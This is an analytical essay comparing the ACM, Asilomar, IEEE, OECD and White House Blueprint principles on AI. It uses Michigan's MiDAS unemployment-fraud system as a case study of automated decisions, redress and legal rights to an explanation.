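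According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the fraud detection software spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost his job and claimed benefits. The software would have credited him with $500 in each week, including the eight in which he had no work, and flagged the mismatch with his reports as possible fraud.

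MiDAS then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to respond. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, automatically led to a finding of fraud, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). MiDAS then sent a notice of the finding, which claimants had 30 days to protest. After that, the finding became final, and the state could demand repayment and penalties, seize tax refunds and garnish wages.

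In Michigan, a timely protest did not always stop the state's unemployment agency from taking a person's money. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency accused Grant Bauserman in December 2014 of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested online within the deadline. The agency forwarded his protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before it had reviewed his evidence. After the review, it declared its findings "null and void" that September and returned the money.

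The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency confirmed in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that it had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Its reviews then produced several error rates. FOX 17 (2016) reported the result of the first review. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the figures for cases in which staff had taken some part. For the final review, MIRS News Service (2017) gave the rate for computer-decided cases, and WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gave the overall rate.

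| Batch | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, completed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Cases with some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer-decided cases, final review, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| All cases in the final review | 62,784 | 70% |

The often-quoted 93% therefore describes only the first batch, and 85% is the better figure for the computer's own decisions. That figure still excludes people who appealed, because the final review covered only cases without an appeal. The state auditor examined appeals separately and found that only 8% of them affirmed the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 8% is weak evidence about everybody else.

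The agency refunded $20.8 million after the final review, but refunds could not undo the foreclosures, vehicle repossessions and bankruptcies that Carr describes among the people accused. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that they could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to due process, because no other adequate remedy existed. Two of the dissenting justices objected that only the legislature may create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages on the facts of this case.

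The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge approved it in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. It covered about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system had wrongly accused. A 2019 ruling on deadlines had limited the case to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. The settlement averages around $6,700 per person before legal fees.

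Claims against individual officials were less successful. In June 2023 the federal appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could appeal at several levels before the state took anything from them, and no earlier case had clearly established that these procedures were inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

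### The six sets applied to Michigan

The ACM's 2017 principle on redress would have changed little in Michigan, which already had the mechanisms the principle calls for. State law let claimants ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the courts. Tens of thousands of people still had wrong findings against them. The accountability principle would have been more useful, because it makes the agency responsible for every finding, whether or not anyone there could explain it.

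Baeza-Yates and Matthews would also have required the agency to document, once problems came to light, how it would fix them and when it would suspend the system. This might have shortened the 22 months in which the computer decided cases. They also call for people to step in when a system reports low confidence in an output, but that safeguard would probably have failed because MiDAS followed fixed logic trees, which apply a rule with the same certainty whether it is right or wrong.

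Under the OECD's principles, the agency should have told claimants which factors and logic produced the accusation. A notice disclosing that wages had been averaged would have immediately shown many of them what to dispute. In 2016 the state auditor found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). It is doubtful, though, whether software built on fixed logic trees "infers" its outputs, as the OECD's definition of an AI system requires.

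IEEE's principles would have made the basis of each finding discoverable. Its register would also have helped the plaintiffs in the federal case work out whom to sue, a question that took up years of the case. They first sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees. But IEEE's principles on transparency and accountability would not have given Bauserman a hearing any sooner.

The Asilomar principles would have done the least. Michigan arguably met principle 7, because investigators eventually found out why the system caused harm. Under principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the agency's managers made that choice.

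The Blueprint fits the case best, and may have been written with it in mind. It describes an unnamed fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance that led to withheld wages and seized tax returns, with no chance for people to explain themselves. It classes systems that can withhold wages or impose immediate financial penalties as time-critical, which means human review should be available at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs. Under that standard, the agency should have examined Bauserman's protest before it took his refund. One weakness of the Blueprint is that it lets organisations simplify an explanation to reduce the risk of fraud, and a fraud-detection agency would be quick to use that exception.

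### When review is a formality and explanations mislead

Putting a person in the process does not guarantee that anyone thinks about the case. In Michigan, the agency later overturned 47.5% of the cases in which staff had taken some part. That rate was lower than for cases the computer handled alone, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure what the staff contributed. The agency said it had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the overturned cases that involved staff, so the people and the software were making the same mistake.

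The plaintiffs in the federal case argued that agency employees applied the decision trees as rigidly as the computer did, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. After the agency handed all fraud decisions to staff, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Metro Times that staff still applied many of the abusive standards.

The White House office acknowledged that people make mistakes and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In one of its examples, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She found the cause of the error, but her doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without pain relief. The office therefore recommended regular training and continuing assessment for human reviewers, and a governing body with the power to change how they work. It also wanted organisations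 to publish the number of requests for review, the waiting times and an evaluation of the process.

These replies are good, but they rely on the organisation to examine itself honestly. Publication is the most useful of them because it lets outsiders notice a problem. A published figure showing that 92% of appeals against fraud findings succeeded would have been hard to defend for long. The ACM's texts have less on the quality of review, but under their accountability rule the institution is responsible in any case, so an employee's rubber-stamp approval does not protect it.

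Explanations can also mislead. Baeza-Yates and Matthews accepted that a wrong explanation may be worse than none, giving the example of a symptom shared by many illnesses. They thought a more explainable design "may be preferable" for high-impact systems, and denied that such a design is always less accurate. The White House office went further, saying that organisations should use only fully transparent models, whose behaviour they can explain in advance, where the stakes are high. It also said that an explanation should include error ranges where appropriate.

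A transparent model avoids the problem of rationalisation because nobody has to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards, but that reasoning can still be incorrect. Anyone with access to MiDAS's logic trees could have followed each step, and the averaging of wages would still have been wrong.

### Legal rights to an explanation or an appeal

In the United States, the strongest rights to an explanation are in credit law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders, in certain circumstances, to notify people they refuse credit. The Blueprint quotes the federal consumer finance regulator's view that an applicant's right to specific reasons "is not diminished" because a company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. This is close to the ACM's accountability rule, but it is backed by statute. Welfare claimants have weaker protection. The legal scholar Gilman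 argues that due process, privacy law and anti-discrimination law all protect them inadequately against automated fraud detection.

Two newer laws cover more kinds of decision. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets people ask an organisation to explain a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. Like the OECD's principle, Article 86 provides an explanation but no appeal. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems.

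Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first enacted, is closer to the Blueprint. It requires companies to tell people when an AI system is a substantial factor in an important decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. People who are turned down are entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 legislators moved the starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite the law. Because both laws are under revision, either right may not be available in December 2026 despite the original dates, and anyone who wants to use one would need to check the current text.

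## What each set covers and omits

The six documents differ more on questions around the decision to build a system than on the records, tests, explanations and appeals that matter afterwards. These questions include whether the system should exist, how closely it may monitor people and how much energy it may use. The table leaves out the ACM's 2017 list, which discusses only one of these subjects, discrimination, in any detail.

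| Subject | ACM 2022 | Asilomar | IEEE, first edition | OECD, 2024 text | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | "explicit authorization" and a scientific basis | "beneficial intelligence" as a research goal | Evidence of fitness for purpose | Risk management in each phase | "not deploying" as an option |
| Discrimination | "discriminatory harm" | Not named | Part of human rights | "non-discrimination and equality" | One of the five principles |
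| Privacy | Protection from "malicious parties" | Control of one's own data | Data agency | "privacy and data protection" | One of the five principles |
| Human rights | No principle | "human dignity, rights, freedoms" | First principle | Second principle | Civil rights throughout |
| Work | Hiring, as a high-impact use | No principle | No general principle | "internationally recognised labour rights" | Limits on monitoring at work |
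| Environment | Carbon estimates | None | Part of well-being | "environmental sustainability" | No principle |
| Superintelligence | None | Principle 23 | No general principle | None | None |

### Whether to build the system at all

Baeza-Yates and Matthews put "legitimacy and competency" first among their nine principles. Under this principle, designers need management competence, explicit authorisation, expertise in the field where the system will operate and a scientific basis for its intended use. The people the system affects should widely regard the designers as socially legitimate. Legal and ethical assessments must also confirm that the risks are proportionate to the problem. A footnote gives the example of software that infers personality traits from facial images, which "should not be deployed" because it has no clear scientific basis.

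Suppose an employer wants to buy software that rates job applicants' honesty from video interviews. The vendor could satisfy most of the rules on records, notice and redress by keeping perfect logs, telling every applicant about the software, explaining each score by pointing to eye movements and paying someone to hear appeals. Under the ACM's first principle, the employer still could not buy the software unless the vendor could show that a face reveals honesty.

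IEEE's competence principle concerns how people operate a system, so it would not stop the employer from using this software. It requires creators to specify the knowledge and skill needed for safe and effective operation, and operators to have them. The employer's recruiters could comply by taking the vendor's course and running the software as instructed. IEEE would have to object under its separate principle on effectiveness. But the competence principle does add something to the ACM's list, in which Baeza-Yates and Matthews set no training requirement for the nurse or caseworker who uses the finished product.

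Social legitimacy is the hardest part of the ACM's test to apply. Taxpayers and benefit claimants may disagree about a fraud-detection system, and the ACM offers no method for finding out what either group thinks or deciding between them. The organisation that wants the system also runs the "governance process" that decides whether to deploy it.

### Discrimination, privacy and surveillance

The ACM's advice on discrimination became more practical in 2022. Baeza-Yates and Matthews told organisations to learn, where possible, from measures of actual performance and not only from past decisions, which may themselves have been discriminatory. A bank that trains its software on loan officers' old approvals will copy the officers' prejudices. Training on repayments avoids part of the problem, although the bank has repayment records only for people the officers approved. They also warned that a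 representative dataset does not guarantee a fair system, because data processing, user feedback and the way the system is deployed can all introduce bias.

The Blueprint makes protection from discrimination one of its five principles and gives more detail on method. It recommends equity assessments during design, accessibility for people with disabilities, tests for disparities before and during use, and checks for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. The OECD includes non-discrimination among the values to respect and harmful bias among the risks to manage, but describes no test for either. None of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias or discrimination.

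The ACM's principles protect privacy less than Asilomar's do. The ACM's 2022 privacy principle concerns "risk from malicious parties", so it covers a thief who steals a hospital's records but not a hospital that collects more data than it needs. Asilomar's principle 12 gives people the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate", and principle 13 adds that the use of personal data must not unreasonably curtail their liberty. IEEE's principle of data agency is similar. The OECD mentions privacy and data protection without elaborating, partly because it already has separate standards on both.

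The Blueprint is the only one of the six with detailed rules on consent. It says organisations should collect only the data they need for a specific context and ask permission in short, plain requests. They should rely on consent only where people can give it meaningfully, which a warehouse worker cannot do if she must accept constant monitoring to keep her job. They should also assess surveillance technology before deploying it, and should not use continuous surveillance in schools, workplaces or housing where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities. The nearest equivalent in the ACM's 2022 statement is its example of proportionality, which rejects public video surveillance for a simple prediction task.

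### Human rights, well-being and work

IEEE's first two general principles are respect for human rights and the improvement of human well-being, which creators should treat as a primary measure of success. The operator of a video service that recommends whatever keeps people watching could log every recommendation, explain it and test it for discrimination while users lost sleep. The service would fail IEEE's well-being principle, but it would fail the ACM's principle on harm only if somebody first identified the lost sleep as a harm. IEEE's principle is more demanding but also harder to enforce, because a company can choose the indicator of well-being that makes it look best.

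The OECD covers human rights in the same principle as the rule of law and democratic values. In 2024 it added a passage on misinformation to that principle, with a reminder to respect freedom of expression. On work, the OECD asks governments to provide training, support people who lose their jobs and use AI to improve safety and job quality. It asks less of employers, though it includes risks to labour rights among those that AI actors should manage.

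The ACM has no principle on human rights or on jobs. Baeza-Yates and Matthews mention in their introduction that automated decisions can fail to respect people's rights, but they do not develop the point. Jobs may be missing because of the US committee's charter, which covers public policy on computing "except education and workforce issues", according to the committee's annual report, published by the ACM (2024). The charter can't be the whole explanation, because the European committee helped to write the 2022 statement.

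### Carbon emissions

An environmental principle would have been unusual a few years earlier. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines and found that only one, a 2018 report from the research institute AI Now, discussed the hidden resources that AI depends on, such as energy and the human work of labelling data.

Under the ACM's version, developers should engineer systems to report estimates of their environmental impacts, including carbon emissions from training and use. They should also keep emissions "reasonable given the degree of accuracy required by the context". If one program sorts 94% of customers' emails correctly and another sorts 95% correctly but uses ten times the energy, the developer would need a good reason to choose the second. However, Baeza-Yates and Matthews did not specify how to calculate the estimate, who should receive it or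 what level of emissions is unreasonable.

The OECD focuses on the purposes of AI. It wants stakeholders to pursue good outcomes "for people and the planet", including the protection of natural environments and, since 2024, environmental sustainability. Under this wording, a company could point to software that saves energy in factories without disclosing how much its own data centres use. The ACM's wording is better for measuring the environmental impact of AI itself. The ACM's European committee later made recommendations on greener data centres, which the society's newsletter listed in summer 2025 (ACM (2025)).

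### Arms races, self-improvement and superintelligence

Asilomar is the only set with principles on AI that might greatly exceed human abilities. Five of its 23 principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Asilomar warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI (principle 19), describes advanced AI as a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" (principle 20), and calls for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number (principle 22). Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, only for the benefit of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Under two earlier principles on competition, developers should co-operate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided".

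These principles cover questions that the other five documents barely address, but they rarely specify who should act. Rohde doubted that the advice on co-operation could guide developers whose commercial interests conflicted with it. The advice also offers no way to check whether a rival is co-operating, which a company would want to know before slowing down.

Asilomar's principle 21 names "catastrophic or existential risks", so Hagendorff was wrong to write that none of the 21 guidelines, Asilomar among them, discussed existential threats. Hagendorff suggested that the guidelines neglected the subject because computer scientists had written most of them, and that experts generally considered strong AI a "rather absurd" idea. That description of expert opinion no longer fits the field in 2026.

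The ACM's position changed between its 2022 statement, which does not mention catastrophe, and its principles on generative AI, published eight months later. In the principles, as quoted in ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a post from the society's special interest group on AI, the ACM warns of "significant or even catastrophic harm" and adds that existing safeguards "likely will not suffice". The warning is in the introduction, however, and the ACM did not follow it with a principle on self-improving systems or superintelligence.

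### "Responsible" and "trustworthy"

In the last footnote of its 2022 statement, the ACM explains that it chose the word "responsible" for the title because designers and developers should produce enough evidence of a system's reliability for people to use it responsibly. Baeza-Yates and Matthews argue that the term "trustworthy AI" shifts the burden to users, who must trust a system without sufficient evidence.

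The OECD uses the word "trustworthy" without defining it, although it defines five other terms. In its preamble, it gives a partly commercial reason for wanting AI to be trustworthy, arguing that trust helps people adopt AI and that trustworthiness should become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". This motive matters to regulators because a company can win trust through advertising as well as testing.

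The ACM's criticism of the word "trustworthy" is nevertheless a little unfair. The OECD asks for robustness, traceability and accountability, which would all help to show that a system deserves trust. It also uses both words, calling for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". "Responsible" is still the better word for a list of duties, because only people and organisations can be responsible, whereas "trustworthy" here describes the product.

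The ACM continued to use the language of trust. In autumn 2023 it published *Trusted AI*, a bulletin by Bran Knowles and John T. Richards. Knowles had also contributed to the 2022 statement.

### What the ACM added after 2022

The ACM's principles on generative AI, dated 27 June 2023, cover systems that produce text, images, code and other content. ACM SIGAI lists four new subjects: limits of use, ownership, control of personal data and correctability. The other nine of the thirteen principles come from the ACM's 2022 list. The ACM adapted four of these (transparency, auditability and contestability, environmental impact, and security and privacy) and left five unchanged. It intended the principles for "generative and all other AI technologies", so they also extend the 2022 list.

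The principle on control of personal data fills part of the gap in the ACM's treatment of privacy. Ownership became a pressing issue because developers train generative models on large collections of other people's work. None of the other five documents has a principle devoted to ownership, although the OECD now says AI actors should manage risks to intellectual property rights.

In October 2023 the US committee applied something like the legitimacy test to software for recognising AI-generated text and images, which schools, employers and media companies wanted. In its announcement, the ACM said such content could not be reliably detected at the time, and encouraged institutions not to deploy systems that automatically detect and discard it. The committee allowed detectors a smaller role in preliminary assessments but would not accept their output as proof.

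The committee's other work on AI consisted mostly of responses to government consultations. The ACM report lists eleven policy documents for the year to June 2024, six of them with AI in the title, on subjects including copyright and drug development. Judging by their titles, none appears to replace the principles of 2022 and 2023. The ACM also publishes TechBriefs, including *Trusted AI*, but these are mainly meant to inform readers rather than to set out further principles.

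### Rohde's criticisms and the 2022 statement

Rohde compared the ACM's 2017 list in detail with Asilomar and with the principles of FAT/ML, a research community concerned with fairness in machine learning. Rohde praised the ACM's list for covering the whole process, from data collection to appeals against decisions, and for including policymakers, clients and users as well as programmers. Asilomar was, in Rohde's view, better on human values and research funding but worse at specifying who should act.

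Rohde's most serious criticism of the ACM's content was that it largely ignored ethically appropriate use, which deserved its own criterion. The 2022 principle on legitimacy largely supplies one, but it is a better safeguard against bad science than against bad purposes. A government could authorise a scientifically sound system for tracking dissidents, and the only obstacles would be the requirements for an ethical assessment and social legitimacy, both of which are undefined.

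Rohde also found the list too abstract to act on. Baeza-Yates and Matthews added examples, tiers of impact and a discussion of trade-offs. For instance, they noted that a missed case can be much worse than a false positive in some health care, while in criminal justice a false positive can imprison an innocent person. These additions help a professional choose between two versions of a system, but they still include no thresholds, so two companies could set very different limits and both claim to comply.

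The 2022 statement is still voluntary, but it answers Rohde's complaint that the ACM had neglected policymakers' role in giving the criteria authority. Baeza-Yates and Matthews argued that market forces are unlikely to make companies properly weigh risks to other people, so public policy must "require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, explanation and audits. The words "or at least encourage" make it easy for a reluctant legislator to avoid making these measures mandatory.

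None of the three sets that Rohde examined provided for a ban on systems that fail to meet its criteria. Rohde wanted a categorical ban to be possible where nobody could guarantee that a system was ethical. The ACM still has no such rule, though its footnote on facial images comes close to a ban. Its rule on suspending faulty systems is weaker, because each organisation writes its own conditions. Rohde had a smaller objection that the 2017 list put redress before testing. The new list starts with the decision to build and puts contestability after testing and maintenance.

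### Studies that count topics

Clarke collected 22 documents on AI and eight on the ethics of information technology in general, and merged their contents into 50 principles. Clarke then gave each AI document a point for every principle it reflected at least modestly. The ACM's 2017 statement scored 5, Asilomar 11 and the IEEE's December 2017 draft only 3.

Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, also scored 5, the same as the ACM's principles. Nobody would use Asimov's laws to audit a credit score, so the number is a poor guide to usefulness. It measures breadth, and a passing reference to privacy counts as much as a page of rules on consent. Clarke built the scale from other documents, so a set also scores higher if it resembles them. The ACM set out to cover accountability for algorithms, and a low score for leaving out other subjects is not evidence that it did so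 badly.

The result also depends on which text the researcher scores. Hagendorff checked 21 guidelines for 22 issues and found 18 of the issues in IEEE's first edition, the most of any guideline in the study. Clarke's 3 out of 50 and Hagendorff's 18 out of 22 are too far apart for the different scales to be the only reason. Clarke's score would fit a short list of headline principles, whereas the first edition has 108,092 words by Hagendorff's count.

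Hagendorff's study counted 12 issues each in the Asilomar principles (646 words) and the OECD's (3,249 words). Hagendorff normally counted an issue only if a document discussed it for at least a paragraph, but accepted brief mentions in very short documents, so Asilomar needed to say less about an issue for it to count. The ACM's list was not in the sample. Hagendorff left out guidelines about algorithms in general but included FAT/ML's *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, so the ACM list's absence seems to result from how the sample was chosen and isn't evidence of its quality.

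Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, used software to compare 27 proposals, including the ACM's 2017 list, Asilomar and the second draft of IEEE's general principles. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as fairness, privacy and safety, then expanded them using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. For each keyword, they ranked other words by similarity and kept those that came before the first one with a clearly different meaning. They counted a proposal as covering a topic if any of the resulting words appeared in it.

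Zeng and colleagues found that most proposals did not cover artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which supports the view that Asilomar was unusual in covering them. Their keyword method is less reliable for finer distinctions. They noted that "race" can refer to an arms race in one document and to ethnicity in another. "Validation" and "test" were keywords for safety, so the ACM's principle on validation and testing would count towards safety, although the harm it names is discrimination. Zeng and colleagues cautioned that low coverage may reflect a choice of emphasis, and recommended linking the proposals instead of adopting any single one.

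More recent comparisons focus more on how principles become rules than on individual principles. Yilma (2025), in *From Principles to Process*, compared AI principles with the "internet bills of rights" that governments and campaigners had proposed earlier. An inventory listed 173 sets of AI guidelines in January 2024, but Yilma rarely saw their authors engaging with one another. Rohde's publisher had described the same problem in 2018. Yilma argued that without an institution to continue the work, AI principles would fall into disuse, as many of the internet declarations had.

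Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compared the European Union, the United States, China and IEEE by coding documents from 2017 to 2024 under six headings, from ethical principles to implementation. Du concluded that IEEE's technical standards complement government rules because they offer practical guidance that applies across borders. The study counts how often documents mention a topic, so, like the earlier counts, it measures emphasis. It does not include the ACM in the comparison.
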